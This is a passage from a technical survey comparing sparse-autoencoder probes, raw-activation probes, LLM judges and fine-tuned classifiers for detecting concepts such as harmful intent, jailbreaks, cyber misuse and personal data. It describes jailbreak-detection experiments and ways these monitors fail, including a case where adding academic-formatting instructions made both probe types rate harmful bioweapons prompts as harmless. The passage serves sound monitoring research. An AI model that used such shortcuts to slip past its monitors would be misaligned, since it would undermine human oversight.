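Goodfire could fix the notebook by dividing the texts before looking for candidate features. It would use the training texts to find the 85 features and fit the trees, the validation texts to choose one of the 102,425 trees, and the test texts to score only that tree. Even then, 70% accuracy on 150 test texts would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If labeled texts are scarce, cross-validation can rotate which part serves as the test set, but each rotation has to repeat the whole procedure, including the search for candidate features.

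The threshold should also come from the validation set. It can be a percentile of the scores of texts without the concept, as in DSG. With 100 such texts, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two of them, so a strict limit on false positives requires thousands of ordinary texts.

Spanioli and David use this kind of split, ranking features on one set, choosing the rule on another and testing on a third. Kantamneni and colleagues choose between methods by validation score and warn that picking the best of many SAEs by test score could make SAEs look better than they are. They used test scores to narrow down which SAEs to study, but averaged those scores over all the datasets, so chance had much less effect on the choice.

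A random split can still make a classifier look better than it is if the texts come from only a few sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. Many of the datasets contained only one kind, so a classifier could do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. For a probe on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912, and three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points.

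SAE features have the same weakness. Fomin took the 50 features with the largest weights in an SAE probe and refitted the probe without each dataset in turn. For Llama, 28% of the features lost at least half their weight or changed sign in at least one refit, and for Gemma 3 27B, 44% did. Anyone who plans to use a monitor on new kinds of text should therefore hold out at least one entire source for testing.

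### Layers, widths and pooling compared

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) systematically compared many of these choices in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma Scope SAEs at an early, a middle and a late layer of each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and the chat version of the 9B model. Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic text. In each case they fitted a logistic regression and scored it by five-fold cross-validation.

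Middle layers usually worked slightly better than early or late ones, and the 9B models worked better than the 2B model. To pool the activations, Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature's activations over the text, either using all features or keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest at each token. They also tried binarizing the sums, counting a feature as on if its sum was above 1. Four activations of 0.3 would turn a feature on, but a single activation of 0.9 would not.

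The binarized sum of all features did about as well as the best versions that kept only the strongest features, and it needs no ranking at each token, so it became the default. A classifier using this sum beat both a word-count classifier and a probe on raw activations, although the probe read only the last token while the SAE classifier used the whole text.

Gallifant and colleagues found that wider SAEs gave worse results, especially without binarizing, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that width mattered little. A likely reason for the difference is that Gallifant and colleagues gave the classifier every feature, so a wider SAE meant fitting many more weights to the same number of texts. A probe with 128 selected features stays the same size however wide the SAE is.

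Selecting a subset of features didn't consistently help or hurt. On toxic text in several languages, classifiers using the top 10, 20 or 50 features of the 9B model had the same scores as each other to two decimals. At the late layer, their average F1 was 0.79, against 0.77 for classifiers using all features. At the early and middle layers, the classifiers using all features scored about 0.03 higher.

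The same toxicity data was used to test transfer between languages. The table gives F1 for the 9B model when the classifier was trained on the test language and when it was trained on English. The last column shows how much the two classifiers' 20 most important features overlap, calculated as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Overlap of top features |
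|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

The overlap of 0.237 between the Russian and English classifiers means they shared about 8 of their top 20 features. The Chinese and English classifiers shared about 2. Transfer was better where the overlap was larger, though four languages are too few to establish a pattern.

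Translating the texts into English changed the F1 scores by at most 0.003. If the features had failed to transfer mainly because they were tied to English words, translation should have helped. They may have failed because the datasets differ in content or in what their annotators counted as toxic. However, translation can also soften insults, which may have offset any improvement.

To test transfer between model sizes, Gallifant and colleagues tried to predict whether the 9B chat model would answer a factual question correctly. They ran the question through a model and trained a classifier on its SAE features, with the correctness of the 9B model's answer as the label. Features from the 2B model predicted this about as well as the 9B model's own. F1 was above 0.8 when the prompt included the correct background passage, and about 0.2 lower when the passage was missing or altered.

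Gallifant and colleagues see this as a way for a small model to help oversee a larger one. But the classifier may only be detecting how hard a question is, which both models can represent, rather than anything specific to the larger model's reasoning. The feature labels don't show which explanation is right. For factual questions with the correct passage, the 2B model's top features included "array declarations and manipulations in code" and "currency symbols and monetary values".

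## Do these classifiers beat probes on raw activations?

A raw activation probe learns a concept entirely from labeled examples. On Qwen3-8B it has 4,096 weights to fit, and a few dozen texts can't determine them all well. An SAE probe starts with features that the SAE learned from billions of tokens without labels. If one feature matches the concept, training only has to pick out that feature and set a threshold, so the probe should need fewer examples. It should also generalize better, because a feature for weapons ought to respond to weapons in any kind of text, whereas a raw activation probe may rely on anything that separates its training examples, including punctuation.

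But finding the right feature also takes data. Suppose a developer has five texts with the concept and five without it, and each of 64,000 features fires in a random half of all texts. About 60 features would match all ten labels by chance. Real features fire more rarely, so chance matches are less common, but a developer with a very small training set can still pick the wrong feature.

The main counter-argument is that the encoder computes the features from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation doesn't. The reconstruction error shows that they also miss some of the activation's information. In an online discussion that included Marks, one commenter made the stronger claim that encoders are basically linear, so an SAE probe can learn only some of the rules available to a linear probe.

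A linear probe on SAE features can detect some concepts that a linear probe on raw activations can't, because the encoder's cutoff makes the features a nonlinear function of the activations. Suppose a concept is present when one number in the activation is either above 2 or below −2. A linear probe on that number can't separate those two cases from the values in between. But if one feature fires above 2 and another fires below −2, a probe that adds the two features can detect the concept.

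Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that if 100 out of a million possible concepts are present at once, a nonlinear method could recover them from an activation of about 920 numbers, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 numbers, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. A good SAE could therefore, in principle, recover concepts that a linear probe can't, but only experiments can show whether current SAEs do.

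### An early result on bioweapons prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that features had a slight advantage over raw activations. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, using a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The training data for their SAEs included extra biology text. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

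The training prompts were synthetic. A classifier using each feature's maximum value over the prompt did as well as one using raw activations, or slightly better, on other synthetic prompts. On a test set called "human", raw activations did slightly better. The feature classifier led most clearly on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations.

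But the feature classifier had also learned a shortcut, which the features made easy to find. One feature fired on instructions about academic formatting. These were more common in the harmless training prompts, so the classifier counted the feature as evidence that a prompt was harmless. When Bricken and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated almost all of them harmless.

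They also trained a classifier on the SAE's error alone, and it performed about as well as the classifiers on features or raw activations, so the error evidently held plenty of information about the concept. They suggest that this SAE's training penalty made feature activations too small, which left part of each feature in the error. Where classifiers on features did worse than those on raw activations, adding the error classifier's prediction as an input closed the gap.

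### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the advantage held across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or deciding whether one statement follows from another. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

The probes on raw activations used five kinds of classifier: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbors, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 features. In the main experiments, every method used only the last token.

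They measured how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each task, they picked the raw-activation method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on the test set. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. The gain can be negative, since a method may look best on the validation set by luck and then do worse on the test set.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
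|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Nothing, with up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average AUROC, with SAE probes picked for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples with the concept | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | Worse on average than raw logistic regression |
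| Shifted data | Eight test sets with a new language, altered names or harder examples | Often worse than raw logistic regression |

Validation data can't guide the choice of probe when its labels are wrong or when the test texts are of a different kind. For these last two conditions, the researchers therefore compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations.

The selection rule often picked SAE probes, for up to 40 tasks in some settings, so a failure to select them doesn't explain the missing gain. Across eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU SAE to the Matryoshka version, probe performance improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

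In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that SAE probes at first seemed to beat raw-activation probes on some very noisy datasets, but that this advantage disappeared when they chose methods by validation score instead of test score.

A single feature does show an advantage on one noisy dataset, CoLA, a public collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote most often, followed by a 128-feature probe, with the probe on raw activations far behind. The methods had about the same accuracy on all the sentences together, so the single feature must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labeled ones. A one-feature classifier is probably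 too simple to learn either the annotators' mistakes or all of grammar.

Monitoring often involves scarcer data than any of these tests, with thousands of ordinary texts but only a few examples of the problem. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained raw and SAE probes to recognize spam from one to ten spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of one per spam email raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 and their recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points. On a test of dishonest answers, the gains were 0.055 and 3 points. The benefit didn't clearly carry over from emails to text messages, but collecting more ordinary text takes far fewer resources than training an SAE.

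SAE probes had one advantage in this setting. They kept improving as a language model generated more spam examples to add to the real emails, even at 10 or 20 times the number of real ones. On average across probes, most of the benefit came from the first few generated examples per real email, and large numbers hurt performance.

### Attention-pooled probes

The probes in the 113-task comparison read only the last token, whereas Bricken and colleagues got their best results by taking maximums over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with pooling on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes beat the raw methods on 2.2% of tasks when they read only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used maximums over the text.

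This comparison is unfair because the SAE probes now use the whole text, while the raw probes still use one token. Bricken and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by pooling raw activations in the same way, taking the maximum of each number over all tokens. That works for features because each has its own meaning, but a concept in the raw activations is usually spread over many numbers.

For example, suppose the probe's direction is (1, −1) and a text has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The first token scores 3, which is strong evidence of the concept, and the second scores −3. Taking the maximum of each coordinate across the two tokens gives (3, 3), which scores 0, so the evidence from the first token is lost.

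Kantamneni and colleagues gave the raw probe a better way to read the whole text. An attention-pooled probe learns two directions, q and v:

score = sum over tokens t of w_t × (h_t · v), where w_t = e^(h_t · q) / (sum of e^(h_s · q) over all tokens s)

The direction v measures the evidence for the concept at each token, and q determines how much weight that token gets. Suppose three tokens have evidence of 5, −1 and −1, and their dot products with q are 4, 0 and 0. The weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the text scores 4.8, whereas a plain average would give 1.

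The SAE probes' share of wins fell from 19.6% to 8.7% when the raw methods included these probes and the choice between last-token and pooled versions was based on validation scores for both SAE and raw probes. More than half of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from comparing a classifier that read the whole text with one that read a single token. They still won more often than last-token SAE probes had, so pooling helped them on some tasks.

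### Harmful intent behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task they had chosen because they thought SAEs might do well at it. A probe had to recognize that a user wanted something harmful, even when the prompt contained a kind of jailbreak absent from the training data. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to pick up only the most important concepts, and a probe on raw activations to be more easily misled by accidental patterns.

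The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers applied four jailbreaks to harmful requests. They also made difficult harmless examples by placing a harmful text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. The shifted test set used requests from other sources, two new jailbreaks, and new innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014, and the shifted test set had 3,850.

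A linear probe on raw layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Probes on roughly 5 to 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse than the raw probe on the shifted set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

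The published SAEs for this model had not been trained on chat replies, which might have explained why classifiers on their features did worse than probes on raw activations. The researchers trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap.

To test the effect of the information that the SAE discards, Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on selected features. This probe has as many weights as one trained on the original activations and differs only in lacking the error term. Leaving out the error lowered AUROC by at most 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts. On the shifted set, it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 after the additional training. If the raw probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs, a loss of 0.048 raises that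 to about 1 in 20. Testing only on familiar prompts would have revealed almost none of this loss.

The raw probe scored above 0.999, so this task could show that SAE probes do worse but could hardly show that they do better. The SAE also helped the raw probe. One of the SAE features that best separated the original data responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. The researchers removed such differences before training any of the final probes. Without that cleaning, the raw probe might have learned them and generalized worse.

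Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in the model's internal representations. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. It may also have features for the accidental patterns that are just as clear as those for the real ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. They suspect a mixture of these.

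The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority partly because of this result, the 113-dataset study, and disappointing results in unlearning and steering. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding tasks where they beat simpler methods shouldn't be so hard. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling model behavior and finding faults in datasets.

### Would perfect features have helped?

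Marks objected that these experiments don't test how well an SAE finds a model's concepts. Even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into understandable parts, a probe on a few of those parts might not generalize much better than a probe on raw activations. Marks saw the experiments as testing whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. The arguments for this seemed fairly weak to Marks to begin with, and Marks took a negative result as evidence about interpretability research generally rather than about SAEs.

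Nanda, a coauthor of both studies, replied that people need to detect harmful intent. In Nanda's view, if a linear probe finds that concept and an SAE doesn't, that counts against the SAE, whether the SAE was badly trained or the model has no such concept. Nanda would have accepted slightly worse performance from the SAE probes, but took the clear gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

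The commenter who made the argument about discarded information also pointed out that a model's concept may differ slightly from a benchmark's. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. The raw probe can fit the benchmark's labels and score higher, even though the feature may describe the model's concept accurately. A monitor has to use the definition its users care about, so the raw probe would still be the better choice. The feature might be more useful for predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

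Another commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave reasons why probes on even an ideal SAE could do worse than raw probes on the 113 tasks. The study used the same layer for every task, and the model may represent some of the concepts at a different layer or not at all. Other concepts may need more features than the SAE probe can use. A raw probe can still combine many weak clues in these cases. In a reply, someone agreed that trying several layers would be fairer but doubted that it would make a big difference.

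Current SAEs are far from ideal. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the researchers know which features are present in each one. Logistic regression on these activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. However, the logistic regression probes could learn from more than a million labeled activations, so this is weak evidence about how the two methods compare when labeled data is scarce.

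Barin-Pacela and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in tests with new combinations of familiar concepts. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower method that searches for the best set of features for each activation. This method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true feature directions, but when given the directions the SAE had learned, it did not close the gap because many of them were substantially wrong. On real activations from Pythia-70M, a very small model, the slower method with separately learned directions was the only sparse-feature approach to beat raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it did better than TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. Sparse features may therefore have an advantage over raw activations, but current SAEs don't achieve it.

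Marks thinks it would be fairer to let people use their understanding of the features, by keeping the relevant ones or removing those that reflect an accidental pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks where SAE probes generalized poorly. A language model ranked each probe's eight features by relevance to the task, based on their labels. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop in the probes' AUROC caused by the shift.

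In one of these tasks, a person choosing features by their labels would have kept a feature that failed in translation. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the top feature's label was "mentions of living rooms". The feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on the same texts translated into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. In the bioweapons experiment, by contrast, features handled translation better than raw activations did, so neither result can be assumed to hold for translation in general.

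Marks's example is a classifier that predicted occupation from biographies and had come to rely on gender. Researchers removed its gender-related features without collecting new examples that separated gender from occupation. A probe on raw activations can't be corrected this directly, because its weights have no labels. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this task, so it is unclear how much the method helps with cues that are harder to delete.

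### Limited computation and prompted probes

Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about SAE probes in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. They tested probes for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and film review sentiment. Their SAE probes took each feature's maximum activation over the text and used the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes.

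Their recommendation depends on how much computation is available while the monitor runs. An ordinary probe needs very little, because it reads activations the model has already computed. Among such methods, the pooled SAE probe generally did better than a probe on the last token's raw activations. For harassment, with plenty of training data, even ten features gave competitive results.

If the monitor can run the model again, it can add a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and probe the activation at the end. Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing. It was usually the best method when training examples were scarce, and it performed about as well as SAE probes when examples were plentiful. Combining the two methods brought little improvement.

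Putting the question at the end limits the extra computation. Suppose a service checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of content, with a 20-token question for each. If the prompt also names the kind of content before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of more than 10,000 tokens. If each question comes only at the end, the model can process the conversation once and then the ten questions, for a total of about 1,200 tokens. In the experiments, putting the question only at the end worked almost as well as also naming the content at the start.

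Film reviews were an exception: with few training examples, the pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token methods. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the model combines information about the whole review at the last token, so the other tokens mostly add noise. An SAE probe that used only the last token did better, and a version that used the encoder's scores before the cutoff was competitive with the raw probe.

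They also tested how well the probes generalized by training them on English and testing on other languages, or training them on single messages and testing on conversations. Relative to their performance on familiar data, SAE probes generalized worse than raw last-token probes in two of four comparisons. Prompted probes generalized at least as well as raw ones in all four.

However, the raw probes in this study used the last token or simple pooling, and the researchers didn't test an attention-pooled probe. Such a probe also needs no second run of the model, and adding one removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins in the 113-dataset study. The recommendation to use SAE probes when computation is limited therefore still needs to be checked against attention-pooled probes.

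*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests attention-pooled probes, without SAEs, when a question is added after the text. The probes had to recognize malicious prompts from datasets held out of training. Adding the question raised their performance by 0.8 to 2.3 points on average, depending on the model. Prompting therefore helps even when a probe on raw activations already uses activations from the whole text.

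In the same *Prompted to Discriminate* experiments, a suffix that offered a choice between A and B without naming the concept worked almost as well as one that named it, within 0.3 points on average across the pooled probes. This casts doubt on Tillman and Mossing's suggestion that prompting works because naming the concept leads the model to collect the relevant information at the last token. Asking for some kind of classification may be enough, at least for malicious prompts.

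### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared different pairs of classifiers, as the table shows.

| Study | What the SAE probe read | What the raw probe read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Last token, or maximum over the text | Last token, or maximum of each number | Features slightly ahead on synthetic prompts, raw slightly ahead on the "human" set |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | Last token | Last token | SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks |
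| Kantamneni and colleagues, pooled test | Last token, or maximum over the text | Last token, or attention over the text | SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks |
| Smith and colleagues | Maximum over the text, or one fixed token | Maximum over the text, or one fixed token | Raw ahead on shifted data |
| Tillman and Mossing | Mainly maximum over the text | Mainly last token | SAE probes generally ahead, except on film reviews |

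The two studies that favored SAE features compared pooled SAE probes with raw-activation probes that used only one token or pooled poorly. So did the comparison in the previous section, where summed SAE features beat raw activations on safety tasks. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) shows how much a last-token probe can miss. Its probes used no SAE and predicted harmful replies from a model's written reasoning. Their average AUROC was 92.5% with max-pooling and 72.0% with only the last token, and max-pooling was better in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

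Max-pooling doesn't always help. Tillman and Mossing found that it made their probes on raw activations worse. Smith and colleagues found that it made little difference, probably because the activations at the end of the user's message already contained the evidence of harmful intent.

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the choice of baseline matters but caution against attributing the whole difference in results to pooling. The positive study on safety tasks and the largely negative one on 113 datasets both tried pooling, and they also differed in their models, data and method of choosing features. The 113-dataset study kept at most 128 features, which can miss a concept spread over hundreds, while the default classifier in the safety study used all of the features.

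The studies also differ in how they trained their SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on extra biology text before testing them on biology prompts, and Smith and colleagues closed half of the gap with raw-activation probes by training their SAEs on chat data. Public SAEs trained on general text may lack good features for a narrow task. Training an SAE on text from the task could fix this, but a fair comparison would have to account for the extra text and computation.

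To settle the disagreement, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose experiments that vary the pooling, feature selection and classifier complexity one at a time, for both raw activations and SAE features. The model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort would stay constant. They consider feature selection a possible but unproven explanation until someone runs these experiments.

A well-tuned probe on raw activations is the recommended starting point for a concept known in advance. SAE probes can still do better on particular tasks, as they did in a test at the Japanese company Rakuten, so a developer who already has a suitable SAE can also test them on validation data with little extra work. The case for training a new SAE is stronger when the same features will be used for many different questions, including questions about concepts nobody has yet thought to label.

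## How do they compare with LLM judges, fine-tuned classifiers and annotation?

Probes, LLM judges, fine-tuned classifiers and annotation can all be used to find a concept in text. They differ in what a developer has to supply at the start and in how much it costs to check each new text.

| Method | Written definition | Labeled examples | Computation per text | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
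| Human annotation | Yes, as guidelines | Only to check agreement | None, but a person's time | No |
| LLM judge | Yes, as a prompt | Only to test it | A full run of a language model | No |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Only to produce the labels | Usually hundreds or more | A run of a small model | No |
| Activation probe | Only to produce the labels | From a handful to a million | Almost none if the model is running anyway | Yes |
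| SAE probe | Only to produce the labels | From a handful to a million | The same, plus the SAE's encoder | Yes, and a suitable SAE |
| One feature found by its label | A phrase to search for | Only to test it | The same, plus one row of the encoder | Yes, and a suitable SAE |

A linear probe needs far less computation than an LLM judge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports about 377,000 operations per token for one that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, so even a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 42,000 times as many.

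A developer gets that price only by reading the activations of a model that is already running. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't see the activations, so it has to run a second, open model, called a sidecar, and add its cost to the monitor's.

Labeled examples are easier to get now that language models can write the labels. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) trained DeBERTa, a small model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to find claims in research papers. Its F1 was 0.877 when it was trained on labels from a majority vote of language models, while classifiers trained only on a small set of human labels averaged 0.812. Labels from a single language model passed on that model's bias. A classifier trained on Gemma's labels had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.95, while one trained on Qwen's had a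 precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71.

### Personal information in messages to Rakuten's agents

Rakuten wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agents before outside model providers received them. The messages were in English and Japanese. Missing a name or address was worse than raising a false alarm, and the company didn't want to train on its customers' real data, so all the training texts were synthetic. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the detector that the two companies built, which works in four steps:

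1. Split each message into pieces of at most 128 tokens and run them through Llama 3.1 8B as a sidecar.
2. Take the activation at every token after layer 12.
3. Encode it with an SAE of 32,768 features, trained on English and Japanese web text.
4. Let a random forest assign the token to one of five classes: name, address, phone number, email address or none of these.

The researchers compared this SAE probe with activation probes, which used XGBoost or a random forest, and with two attention probes, one on raw activations and one on SAE features. They also fine-tuned DeBERTa for the task. They tested the methods on synthetic messages like the training data, on a mixture adjusted to resemble production traffic, and on real messages.

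The SAE probe had higher recall than the other probes and generalized much better from synthetic to real messages. Performance dropped the most for the activation probes, with the attention probes in between. DeBERTa, though much smaller than Llama, equaled the SAE probe on exact matches and outperformed it on partial ones.

An exact match means the detector marked precisely the tokens of a name or address. A partial match means it marked at least half of them as some kind of personal information. Neither score measures leaks directly. For a ten-token address, marking six tokens is a partial match but leaks the other four. Marking all ten and one extra token leaks nothing but doesn't count as an exact match.

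Goodfire also prompted general-purpose language models to do the task. The SAE probe's F1 was 96%. GPT-5 Mini performed comparably at ten times the cost, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so at 500 times the cost. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the probe reads, reached only 51% as a judge.

Rakuten put the SAE probe into production. Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs for language model guardrails, but it sells such systems and so has an interest in the result. Its customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, reports a saving of 15 to 500 times and "best-in-class recall", although DeBERTa did as well or better in the study.

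### Why SAE features won this time

The result surprised Goodfire because Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. had found little or no advantage for SAE probes. Goodfire offers four possible reasons for the difference.

The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier tests. But SAE probes often did worse than raw-activation probes under those earlier shifts, so a larger shift would have to reverse that pattern for SAE probes to do better.

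The SAE was also narrower, with eight features for each number in the activation, compared with 32 in most earlier studies. In wider SAEs, one concept tends to split into several narrow features, and a small training set may not cover them all. The study doesn't measure this effect separately. In a separate test on Japanese text, the SAE probe won with the wider ratio, but only on texts similar to the training data.

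The third reason is that the detector classifies single tokens, whereas the earlier studies classified whole prompts. This makes the comparison with the activation probes easier to interpret, because both methods classify one activation at a time and pooling can't favor either.

Finally, much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. Goodfire's data supports this explanation better than the others, because the SAE probe did not beat the activation probe on English text alone. But the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so the results for the two languages aren't strictly comparable.

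SAE probes also did better when Goodfire corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training labels, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues had found the opposite, but they corrupted labels by flipping yes to no. Goodfire's wrong labels turned one kind of personal information into another, such as a name into an address, so none of them marked personal information as harmless.

The type of classifier mattered too. A decision tree splits on one number at a time, which suits SAE features better than raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Goodfire also tried logistic regression on raw activations and found that XGBoost did better. SAE features weren't enough by themselves either, since the attention probe that used them did worse than the random forest.

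Goodfire says that in some settings a developer shouldn't choose probes over a fine-tuned model. It argues that probes make it easier to add tasks later. To detect a new kind of information, a developer using a fine-tuned classifier has to either retrain it without harming its existing abilities or run a second one. If a sidecar is already running, a new probe adds little overhead and leaves the existing probes unchanged.

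### Reading activations and using SAE features are separate gains

Although the scores of 96% and 51% come from the same model, the difference between them doesn't show how much SAE features help, because the probe had two other advantages over the judge. It had learned from labeled examples, while the judge had only a prompt, and it read Llama's activations directly, while the judge had to put its answer into words. An ordinary activation probe has both advantages, and Goodfire notes that it offers the same cost saving. Measuring what the features add therefore requires comparing SAE probes with activation probes.

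Monitors without an SAE show how well a probe works on raw activations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one for Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, reads one layer at each token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They compared it with general-purpose language models that scored one passage at a time, with the earlier conversation as context. The table shows Kimi K3, the strongest of these judges at the same setting. They set each method's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data.

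| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages found | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Conversations with harmful passages found | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Isolated harmful requests found | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |

The 20-point gap in the first row shrinks to 1.5 points when the task is only to decide whether a conversation contains anything harmful. The probe's advantage is mainly in locating the harm, which matters if a program has to intervene at the right moment. On isolated requests, all three judges in the study did better than the probe when only a few false alarms were acceptable.

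The probe also depended on a language model for its training. A judge produced more than a million labels, using several calls to the model per passage to work through a fixed set of policy questions. The judges in the comparison had one call per passage. In effect, Alfano and colleagues trained a fast probe to imitate a slow, careful judge, and the probe then outperformed the single-call judges at the same task.

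Probes on raw activations also compare well with fine-tuned classifiers. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reported that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size. Detectors made by retraining the model's final layer beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers against a fixed collection of jailbreaks.

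### Labeling features instead of texts

Annotation means labeling every text in a collection, often so that researchers can count or compare what the texts contain. Human annotation is expensive. For TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label, so 3,800 labels cost $316 from people and about $4 from GPT-5.2.

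Studies usually measure how well annotators agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of texts and would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.5. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car descriptions, a language model agreed with people (κ = 0.682) at least as well as people agreed with each other (0.641). For transcripts of stories told in Mandarin, *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) found that the best language model reached 0.794 and a small local one 0.530, compared with 0.872 between people. People took 24 hours to check the language model's work, compared with an estimated 69 hours to annotate entirely by hand.

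With an SAE, a language model can label features instead of individual texts. It labels each feature once, and one run of the SAE then checks a text for thousands of concepts. Labeling the features has become cheap. EleutherAI estimated that its $1,300 labeling job would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to describe how collections of text differ. They ran model replies through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with about 65,000 features, then compared how often each feature fired in each collection. A language model relabeled the 200 features with the largest differences and summarized them as hypotheses. In the baseline methods, a language model read the replies to each prompt side by side, listed the differences, and then summarized or clustered them.

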